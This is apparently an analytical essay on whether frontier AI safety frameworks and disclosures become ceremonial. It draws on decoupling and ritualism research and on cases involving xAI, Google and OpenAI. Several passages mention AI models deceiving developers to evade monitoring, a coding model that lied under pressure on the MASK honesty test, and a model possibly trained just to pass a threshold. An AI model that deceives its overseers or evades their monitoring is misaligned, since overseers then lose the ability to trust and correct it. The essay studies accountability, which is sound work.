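# Ritualized compliance and decoupling in frontier AI safety disclosures

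## What frontier AI safety reports are for, and when one counts as ceremonial

Frontier AI safety disclosures are documents in which the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, explain how they look for and respond to severe dangers in those models. These dangers include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and California has required them by law since January 2026. Their purpose is to let the company and the people its models affect use what the company knows about a model when they make decisions.

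The connection between safety reporting and decisions can fail. Researchers who study audit and regulation have described organizations that keep checking and reporting but make their decisions independently of both. They call it ritualism when people follow the required procedures but lose sight of the goal those procedures serve. Whether AI companies' safety reporting has become ritualistic depends on what the reports contain, who reads them, and when in a model's life cycle they appear.

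### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards), and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Company staff write the framework and are its most important readers because they have to work from it. Regulators, researchers and rival companies also read it.

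A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its test results, safeguards and known limits. The company writes it for a public audience of researchers, journalists and business customers, sometimes drawing on work by outside testers. A risk report appears periodically and gives the company's overall judgement of the risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic made such reports part of its policy in 2026.

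Other documents go to governments and stay confidential. In California they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a secure portal for reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may see them, though possibly with passages blacked out as trade secrets.

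The summaries of internal use have even fewer readers. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute requires the Office to review incident reports and allows officials to share those reports with the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but it has no similar provisions for reviewing or sharing the summaries.

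### One model, from threat to publication

Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose assistant and works under rules like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts.

The company starts from a threat, such as a person with basic technical training using the model to make a known biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology when it gives such novices meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The company then tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered the questions in LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark. Suppose the invented model does well on the benchmark and helps the novices a little.

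Somebody now has to judge whether "a little" is "meaningful", because no score settles that. The judgment matters because, under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level is not released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The company may have to add filters, restrict access, or tighten security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it). Its leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card.

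The written record can influence some of these steps and only describe others. The framework exists before the tests, so its wording can determine which tests the company runs and which results count as bad. An internal draft of the findings can influence the judgement, the safeguards and the release if the people in charge read it while they can still change their decisions. The published card usually comes too late to influence those decisions. SB 53 lets a company publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a card published on the morning of the launch can only describe the decision to launch.

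A safety report may affect what its readers do. A hospital may decide against buying the model, or an official may start asking questions. The prospect of publication can also affect the company, because if it knows it will have to publish an embarrassing result, it has a reason to fix the problem first.

Companies make some of the most important decisions well before launch. OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. California's summaries of internal use cover that period, but because they are quarterly, they can arrive after the use has begun. Government testers sometimes get access earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five companies to evaluate models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*,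 a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A June 2026 executive order set up a wider, voluntary scheme for such access.

### What the law demands

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of weights, and risks from internal use. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with this requirement. Developers must review their frameworks every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

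The company publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The summaries of internal use are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

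The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a company's failure to follow its own framework. The last ground makes the framework enforceable, although the company chooses what to put in it. A bill analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a deliberate division of labour, in which companies design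 their own practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies verify the claims. The statute covers the companies' role in much more detail than the public bodies' role. Apart from reviewing incident reports, the state has to rely mainly on lawsuits and on employees, whom the law protects from retaliation when they report violations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, as they must in California. New York has put more resources than California into reviewing what developers file. A new office called DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, will oversee compliance, and a new research centre at Binghamton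 University will help it review the frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Illinois will add independent audits from the start of 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these obligations. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before the model goes on the market.

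The table compares the three regimes where they differ most, following AGORA, Infobae and CSIS.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, beneath a binding Act |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | From 10^25 operations, or by decision of the AI Office |
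| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; the company discloses its extent | Optional; the company discloses its extent | Required, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company can find no adequate expert |

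These duties may change again. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed rewriting that clause to preserve more protective state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

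### The test for a ceremonial report

A company can meet all of these duties with a report that makes no difference to anyone. A report is ceremonial if its content could have been different without changing any decision inside or outside the company.

We can apply the test by imagining the same report with the opposite findings. The system card for the invented model concludes that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons. If a finding of substantial help would have led the company to hold back the launch, an official to open an inquiry, or a large customer to wait, then the card was tied to a decision. The card was ceremonial if everyone would have done the same thing anyway.

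"Content" here means the findings and the judgement, since almost any report could be reworded without consequence. A report that clears a model without changing its launch date still passes the test if a bad result would have changed the date. The test applies to the report separately from the work behind it. A company's leaders may take evaluation results very seriously in a private memo and then publish a card too vague for any outsider to use, in which case the card fails the test even though the evaluations mattered.

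The test is easy to pass because a decision by anyone counts. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and a card that no customer reads would pass if it led a legislator to draft the next bill differently. A stricter test, requiring that a report be able to change the release itself, would exclude nearly every card published on launch day, including useful ones.

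Nobody can observe what a company would have done if its safety report had contained different findings. Outsiders have to infer this from evidence such as a postponed launch or a safeguard the company added after a bad result, and that evidence is often private.

A lie is one of four things that can look like a ceremonial report to outsiders. If a company falsely claims that independent experts tested its model for biological risks, and a customer buys the model because of that claim, the lie has changed a decision, as the company intended. A ceremonial report can be entirely accurate. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company does not break that rule by publishing an accurate report that nobody uses.

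An honest mistake can be just as consequential. Suppose that testers prompt a model clumsily, get low scores, and wrongly report in good faith that it cannot help with an attack. The company relies on the report and releases the model with light safeguards. This risk is familiar in AI testing, yet only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained plans to draw out a model's full abilities. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

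A published report may also lack detail because of justified secrecy. A company can remove the details of how it guards its model weights to keep them from thieves, while its own security staff keep using the full text. SB 53 permits such redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The trade-secret ground is the easiest to apply too broadly, and CalMatters calls it a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models. A reader can tell very little from a redaction alone about whether a report is ceremonial, because that depends on whether anyone who can act on the missing passage gets to see it.

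The last is a policy that the company has not yet carried out. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. Until it is ready to deploy one, it can lack these tests without breaking its commitment. If it deployed such a model without them and continued to operate that way, the delay would become decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies or reports and what it does or achieves. In policy–practice decoupling, the organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, while in means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

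## Commitments on paper that practice does not follow

The theory of decoupling began when Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so much formal structure if it does so little to control the work. The usual explanation was that departments, rules and plans coordinate complicated work, but researchers who studied organizations from the inside kept finding staff who broke the rules and managers who never carried out their own decisions.

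### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan's answer starts outside the organization, with the ideas people share about what a properly run school, hospital or company has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas myths because people take the value of such structures for granted without checking whether they improve the work. Adopting the expected structures makes it easier for an organization to raise money and survive, and going without them makes it look negligent. No Smoking signs protect a building's owner from accusations of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Economic forecasts can win over a company's investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts as evidence that they were careful.

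The expected structures then interfere with the work. They are too general to fit every case, so a government may impose a curriculum that does not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. They also cost money, and different outsiders expect contradictory things. The organization could refuse to adopt the structures, but it would lose support. It could admit that its policies do not fit its work, which would discredit the policies, or promise to reform, which would discredit what it does now.

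An organization can avoid these problems by decoupling, which means keeping the policy but letting staff work around it. Managers leave the real decisions to professionals, set vague goals and collect little information about results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore how many they cure.

An inspector who compared the policy with the work would record the gap, so the organization keeps inspection to a minimum or makes it a formality. Its members assume that their colleagues act in good faith. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments accept credentials and stated goals at face value because that is easier than checking. None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who believe in an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make it function, and they took no position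 on whether decoupled organizations serve society badly.

They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate one of its graduates. An AI company partly resembles both the carmaker and the school. Its customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code, but they cannot easily tell whether it would help someone build a weapon.

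The theory predicts that organizations will adopt an expected structure even when there is no evidence that it works, and that those that adopt it will attract more support than equally efficient ones that do not. It also predicts that companies in the same industry will have similar policies but quite different practices, and that they will resist outside evaluation. Meyer and Rowan suggested testing the prediction about support by experiment. Researchers could show banks two companies that differ only in whether they back their plans with economic projections, and see whether the banks would lend more to the one that does.

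The theory would be undermined if organizations dropped expected structures as soon as they proved useless, if supporters deserted every organization whose practice strayed from its policy, or if policies governed the work just as closely when nobody could check the results as when everybody could. One company that keeps its word does not refute it, because Meyer and Rowan placed organizations on a scale from those that depend on efficient production to those that depend on conforming to expectations. A defender can explain almost any well-behaved organization by moving it towards the production end, which makes the theory hard to test. The theory also does not predict which of two companies under the same pressure will keep its promise.

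### Promises that researchers could count

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied companies that announced share buybacks but did not carry them out. In the 1980s, investors were pressing large American companies to show that managers served the shareholders. One way was to spend spare cash buying back their own shares. The board approves a plan to buy a certain number of shares, the company announces it, and the share price usually rises. But the plan sets no date for the purchases, and the managers may buy few or none.

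Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized firms, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. The firms bought an average of 9% of the shares available under a plan per year over the five years after adopting it. Under their earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

Firms bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac's measure of this power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms also bought back less when they shared directors with companies that had announced buybacks and not carried them out, especially if the chief executive was powerful.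 Firms that had adopted long-term pay plans for executives and then granted few of the promised shares were also less likely to complete their buybacks. Westphal and Zajac concluded that executives who want to keep control of the cash learn, from their own experience or from other boards, that announcing a buyback is often enough.

These effects are small. A one standard deviation increase in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of available stock bought each year. Sharing directors with firms that had bought everything, rather than with firms that had bought nothing, made a difference of about two percentage points. The chief executive's power and the example of other firms therefore account for only a little of the shortfall. Companies also have legitimate reasons to stop buying, such as a price war or a lawsuit. Westphal and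 Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argued that such surprises would not be more common at firms with powerful chief executives. An objection that is harder to answer is that a buyback plan with no date is closer to an option than a promise.

Investors did little to punish companies that failed to follow through. Westphal and Zajac cite their own related research, in which share prices rose after companies announced plans they never carried out. In the simpler versions of the analysis, firms with more institutional shareholders completed less of their buybacks, even though large professional investors might have been expected to watch more closely.

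*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. The industry's reputation had fallen sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, whose ten principles and six codes together contained more than 100 management practices.

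The codes specified activities but let each firm decide what results to aim for. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

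King and Lenox could measure performance without the self-assessments because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They collected reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. By this measure, dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme.

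Members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after the launch, so this method had few changes in membership to compare. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up its members' improvement.

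Members may have looked dirtier than they were at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. Their slower progress may also partly reflect the difficulty of improving further after the easy gains. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members may have sped up because the programme drew attention to them. Emissions data also cannot show whether members ignored the codes (policy–practice decoupling) or followed codes that did little to reduce pollution (means–ends decoupling).

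Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later studied the programme with more data in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to account for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary pollution programmes counterproductive, but also cite research that found such programmes quite effective. By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it required every member to obtain independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

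Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises lead to better behaviour. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that committed to police themselves then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

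### Why some firms followed through

In the buyback and clean-air studies, firms kept their promises more often when someone other than their managers could see what they were doing and had the power to object. This was an independent board for buybacks and a regulator for air pollution. Responsible Care originally had no such overseer. King and Lenox suggested that such programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and they contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body could pass its findings to a government regulator. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

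Short and Toffel found that firms that made promises under threat were less likely to keep them, which is surprising if penalties keep firms honest. One explanation is that a threatened firm makes the promise to get rid of the regulator, while a firm that volunteers already means to do the work. Close inspection of everyone would still help, because it makes neglect riskier without pushing reluctant firms into promises. Researchers did not assign the threats at random, so the result does not show that removing them would make firms behave better. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

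Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a company's signature on a commitment, because the firms that most need to change are the least likely to follow through. In the chemical industry, the dirtier firms were more likely to sign up. A company's record is better evidence of how it will behave than its willingness to join.

These researchers could all compare promises with records kept for other reasons, such as share purchases and emissions reports. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of those industries, because no public register lists which dangerous-capability tests a company ran before a launch or which safeguards were working at launch.

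### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers checking whether AI companies keep their commitments have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI developers, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and applied it to the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

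A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections in their guide, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Since secrecy about weights can be justified, a careful company and a careless one might both disclose nothing.

For other commitments, silence is stronger evidence of a breach. If a company promises to publish a report on each new model and no report appears, it has broken the promise. Silence about testing before release is less conclusive. A company that has done the tests can usually say so easily, so silence is a reason for suspicion, but the company may have kept the results private.

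Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous. A company can earn points by describing a practice that its staff do not follow, and Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this response when outsiders reward the description.

### Three disputes over safety frameworks

Sometimes a company publishes enough for critics to accuse it of breaking a specific promise. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has made several such accusations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's case against xAI, Google and OpenAI and reports the companies' replies. She is presenting the accuser's side, so her reading of the commitments and her summaries of the replies call for some caution.

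The case against xAI is the simplest because its commitment was numerical. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state to be true. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks on its own, as coding models increasingly do.

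xAI's argument is reasonable as a criticism of the threshold. People use a coding model differently from a general assistant, and a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how it behaves. But xAI could easily have limited the rule to general assistants when it wrote the framework, and Gallagher describes no such limit. If her description is complete, the release broke the rule.

It is harder to say whether xAI's framework was decoupled from its practice, since decoupling is a lasting gap and this was one release. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the threshold. The published numbers fit three explanations: xAI may have made the model more honest because of the threshold, it may have trained the model until it barely passed, or the score may have been a coincidence.

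Google's dispute concerns an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The version of Deep Think released on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

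When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google's "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations.

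The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove which model was running. Google's first answer would be inadequate even if it were true, because the words Gallagher quotes refer to performance, and an old model with a better reasoning mode can perform much better. The second answer is stronger because the quoted commitment is to evaluate, which a company can do without publishing the results. Only Google knows which tests it ran. If the additional evaluations took place before the launch and covered the severe risks in the framework, Google kept this promise and failed only to publish the results. But "safety evaluations" could also mean routine checks for offensive content, in which case Google did not do what it had promised.

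The third case depends on the meaning of a clause. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that classification required safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. These are separate from safeguards against misuse by users. In the introduction to its safety report on the model, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

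OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, and that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

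Critics could challenge OpenAI because the company had admitted the possible mismatch in its published report, although the admission came 29 pages in. But the model was already on sale, and no independent body was responsible for settling such a dispute before the launch.

### Telling a breach from an ambiguous clause

A company can end a mismatch between its policy and its practice by openly changing the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development. OpenAI instead kept its clause and argued about what it meant, which leaves outsiders to decide whether the company broke a promise or worded it badly. Both are plausible. Companies draft safety frameworks before they have to apply them, and may discover only when assessing a real model that they forgot to write down a condition they intended.

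A company's interpretation of a commitment is more credible if it predates the test results. If OpenAI's staff had written in an internal guide, months before they tested GPT-5.3-Codex, that the safeguards applied only to highly autonomous models, that would be good evidence of an honest drafting mistake, whereas an interpretation that first appeared after the results came in would look more like an excuse. A company also has a better claim to an interpretation it has applied consistently, but there is little past practice to examine here because GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model with a High rating in cybersecurity.

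An interpretation must also give the clause some practical effect. OpenAI's reading makes its duty depend on an ability that it says it cannot robustly evaluate, so the company could release one model after another without establishing whether the duty applied. The safeguard would work as a precaution only if OpenAI treated a model as autonomous until it had good evidence otherwise. OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but the need for such a rule makes its reading a poor one for a document about severe risks.

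Courts sometimes resolve an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. The same approach would make sense for safety frameworks, since the company chooses every word and benefits from any loophole. But if every unclear detail counted as a breach, companies would have a reason to publish fewer details, because it is easier for critics to show that a company broke a promise of specific safeguards at specific thresholds than a promise of "appropriate measures".

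A California court could now have to decide such a case, because SB 53, which makes frameworks enforceable, was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A lawsuit could give the state access to evidence the Midas Project lacks, including drafts and messages that would show how OpenAI's staff understood the clause before they knew the model's rating.

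## Procedures that are followed but miss their purpose

The Midas Project accused three companies of not doing what their frameworks required. A company can also do everything its policy requires without making anyone safer. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means–ends decoupling. They argued that it had become more common than the gap between policy and practice and mattered more.

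### How monitoring changes the problem

Governments, funders and customers now ask organizations to account for far more than they did when Meyer and Rowan wrote, from protecting nature to keeping up staff morale. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes how an organization that adopted a policy for show tends to come under closer monitoring and so puts real effort into carrying the policy out, but may still miss the goal. One of the paper's examples is the British police, who introduced part-time working but gained only slightly more part-time posts.

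Outsiders can check whether an organization does something more easily than whether it works. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a company trained its staff, but may need years to learn whether the training prevented accidents. If outsiders reward what they can check, organizations will supply plenty of it. Where nobody can easily tell whether an activity works, Bromley and Powell expected organizations to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main work.

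Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of decoupling in strategic planning. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities chosen at random from the San Francisco Bay Area. Funders often require a strategic plan, and 93 of the charities had one or were writing their first. Some charities never put their plans into practice, while others planned routinely but with little connection to their main goals. Both failures clearly occur, but a single round of interviews cannot show that one is replacing the other. The claim that means–ends decoupling is spreading therefore rests mainly on the reasoning about monitoring.

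Bromley and colleagues judge a practice by whether it serves the organization's core goals. By that standard, a bank's recycling programme is decoupled even if the bank recycles everything, because recycling does not help it do banking. A safety rule is better judged by whether it achieves its own purpose, because testing for dangerous abilities may prevent a disaster even if it does not increase an AI company's sales.

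### Keeping the rules and dropping the goal

Unlike decoupling, which describes an organization, ritualism describes the people in it. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "ritualism" in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) for people who give up on a goal but keep following the accepted rules for reaching it. Two years later, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, he explained how this happens in offices. An organization needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow the rules and rewards them for doing so, and they eventually value the rules for their own sake. Merton called this the displacement of goals. Percival, in *when the means becomes the end*, gives the everyday example of a form that people complete because they have always completed it.

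Merton's own example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with Richard Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica and then applied for US citizenship. Officials correctly ruled that he did not qualify, because he had been away with the expedition and so had not lived in the United States continuously for five years. The result was absurd because a residence rule presumably exists to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and Balchen had broken his residence by serving on an expedition under the American flag.

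Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite applied Merton's idea to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), which compares nursing-home regulation in the United States, England and Australia. They concluded that ritualism and the gaming of rules held back the quality of care more than open defiance of inspectors did.

Suppose inspectors want nursing-home residents to have some social life, and check this by counting how many attend organized activities. Staff can raise the count by wheeling sleeping residents into the room. The attendance record is accurate and the home passes its inspection, but the residents are as lonely as before. If the inspectors respond by demanding a signed sheet for every session, staff will have less time to spend with residents. The inspectors could learn more by talking to people, but two inspectors might then reach different conclusions about the same home, and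 its owner could challenge a bad rating as a matter of opinion. Counting is easier to defend, which helps explain why regulators keep using it.

Means–ends decoupling can occur without ritualism, so the sincerity of staff is poor evidence that a procedure works. A team at an AI company may care intensely about preventing attacks and still run tests too weak to reveal the danger. The reverse also happens, since a bored technician who checks every valve only because it is on the list may still keep a plant safe.

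A rule's purpose can also be unclear. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that policymakers often promote rituals without expecting organizations to take them entirely seriously. If so, a rule that changes nothing may still have given its promoters what they wanted. Anyone who claims that a safety rule misses its purpose needs evidence of that purpose, such as what lawmakers said when they proposed it.

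### Wijen's trade-off

Bromley and Powell treated the two kinds of decoupling as separate problems. Wijen argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) that fixing policy–practice decoupling can make means–ends decoupling worse. His cases are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which certify that producers treat workers and the environment well.

He starts with three things that make a field opaque. First, problems have complex causes. Poverty, for instance, has economic, social, political and historical causes that affect one another, so a producer who wants to help may not know what to change. Second, practices vary, so a producer who copies a neighbour may copy the wrong practice. Third, behaviour is hard to observe. Shoppers cannot tell from a piece of fruit how the grower treated the pickers, so a grower can pretend to comply and save the cost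 of complying.

These conditions push the people who write a standard to make it strict. With detailed, uniform rules, producers know what to pay attention to. Rewards and inspections make pretending to comply less attractive, and standardized "best practices" show producers how to comply and make them easier to inspect. Wijen expects little real compliance with a standard that lacks these features in an opaque field.

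But the same conditions make strict rules less likely to work. A rule aimed at one of several interacting causes may move the problem elsewhere, and a practice that suits one region may fail in another where circumstances differ. Strict rules also stop producers from using better solutions that the rule-writers didn't think of. Wijen concludes that standards in highly opaque fields can never fully achieve their goals, because the flexibility they need to succeed also makes it easier to adopt them only for show.

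Wijen's main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour, which is meant to protect children from exploitation and is clear enough for inspectors to enforce. A family with a moderate income can manage without its children's work, but a very poor family may depend on it. Wijen quotes an investigation by the Forum of African Investigative Reporters in which many small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce their families' income and their children's chances of going to school. A farm could therefore obey the rule completely and leave its children worse off. Wijen suggests that in very poor regions it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling.

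The example is plausible, but it rests on farmers' predictions of what enforcement might do, and the farmers had an interest in keeping the labour. The passage includes no comparison of school attendance before and after the ban. Wijen's alternative would also be harder to enforce, since an inspector can see that a child is working but not how many hours she has worked that week. His paper is theoretical, and he leaves the testing to others. He also notes that some studies of sustainability standards have found benefits while others have found none.

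The reasoning also has a gap. A rule only loosely connected to its purpose usually does some good when people follow it, so stricter compliance should help a little. Stricter compliance does harm only if the rule has bad side effects, takes resources from something better, or forbids something better. Strict rules can do all of these, but a critic has to show that a particular rule does.

### How far the argument fits frontier AI

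Some problems in AI safety have complex causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the speed of technological change. Nobody can say with confidence how a score on a biology test translates into the chance of an attack. Other causes are much simpler. If a thief copies an unprotected model, everyone knows what went wrong, so strict rules for protecting model weights are unlikely to defeat their own purpose. Wijen limits his argument to opaque fields for this reason, and points out that strict doping tests in athletics do not get in the way of fair play.

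Practices vary in frontier AI too, but not because of the local differences that matter most to Wijen, such as the soils, incomes and customs that vary among farmers in different countries. Frontier AI companies are few, rich and engaged in very similar work, so they have less need for local exceptions. Wijen's argument does apply well to how quickly their circumstances change. He gives the example of fixed fishing quotas, which can fail because fish migrate. A test written for last year's chatbots may be just as badly suited to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

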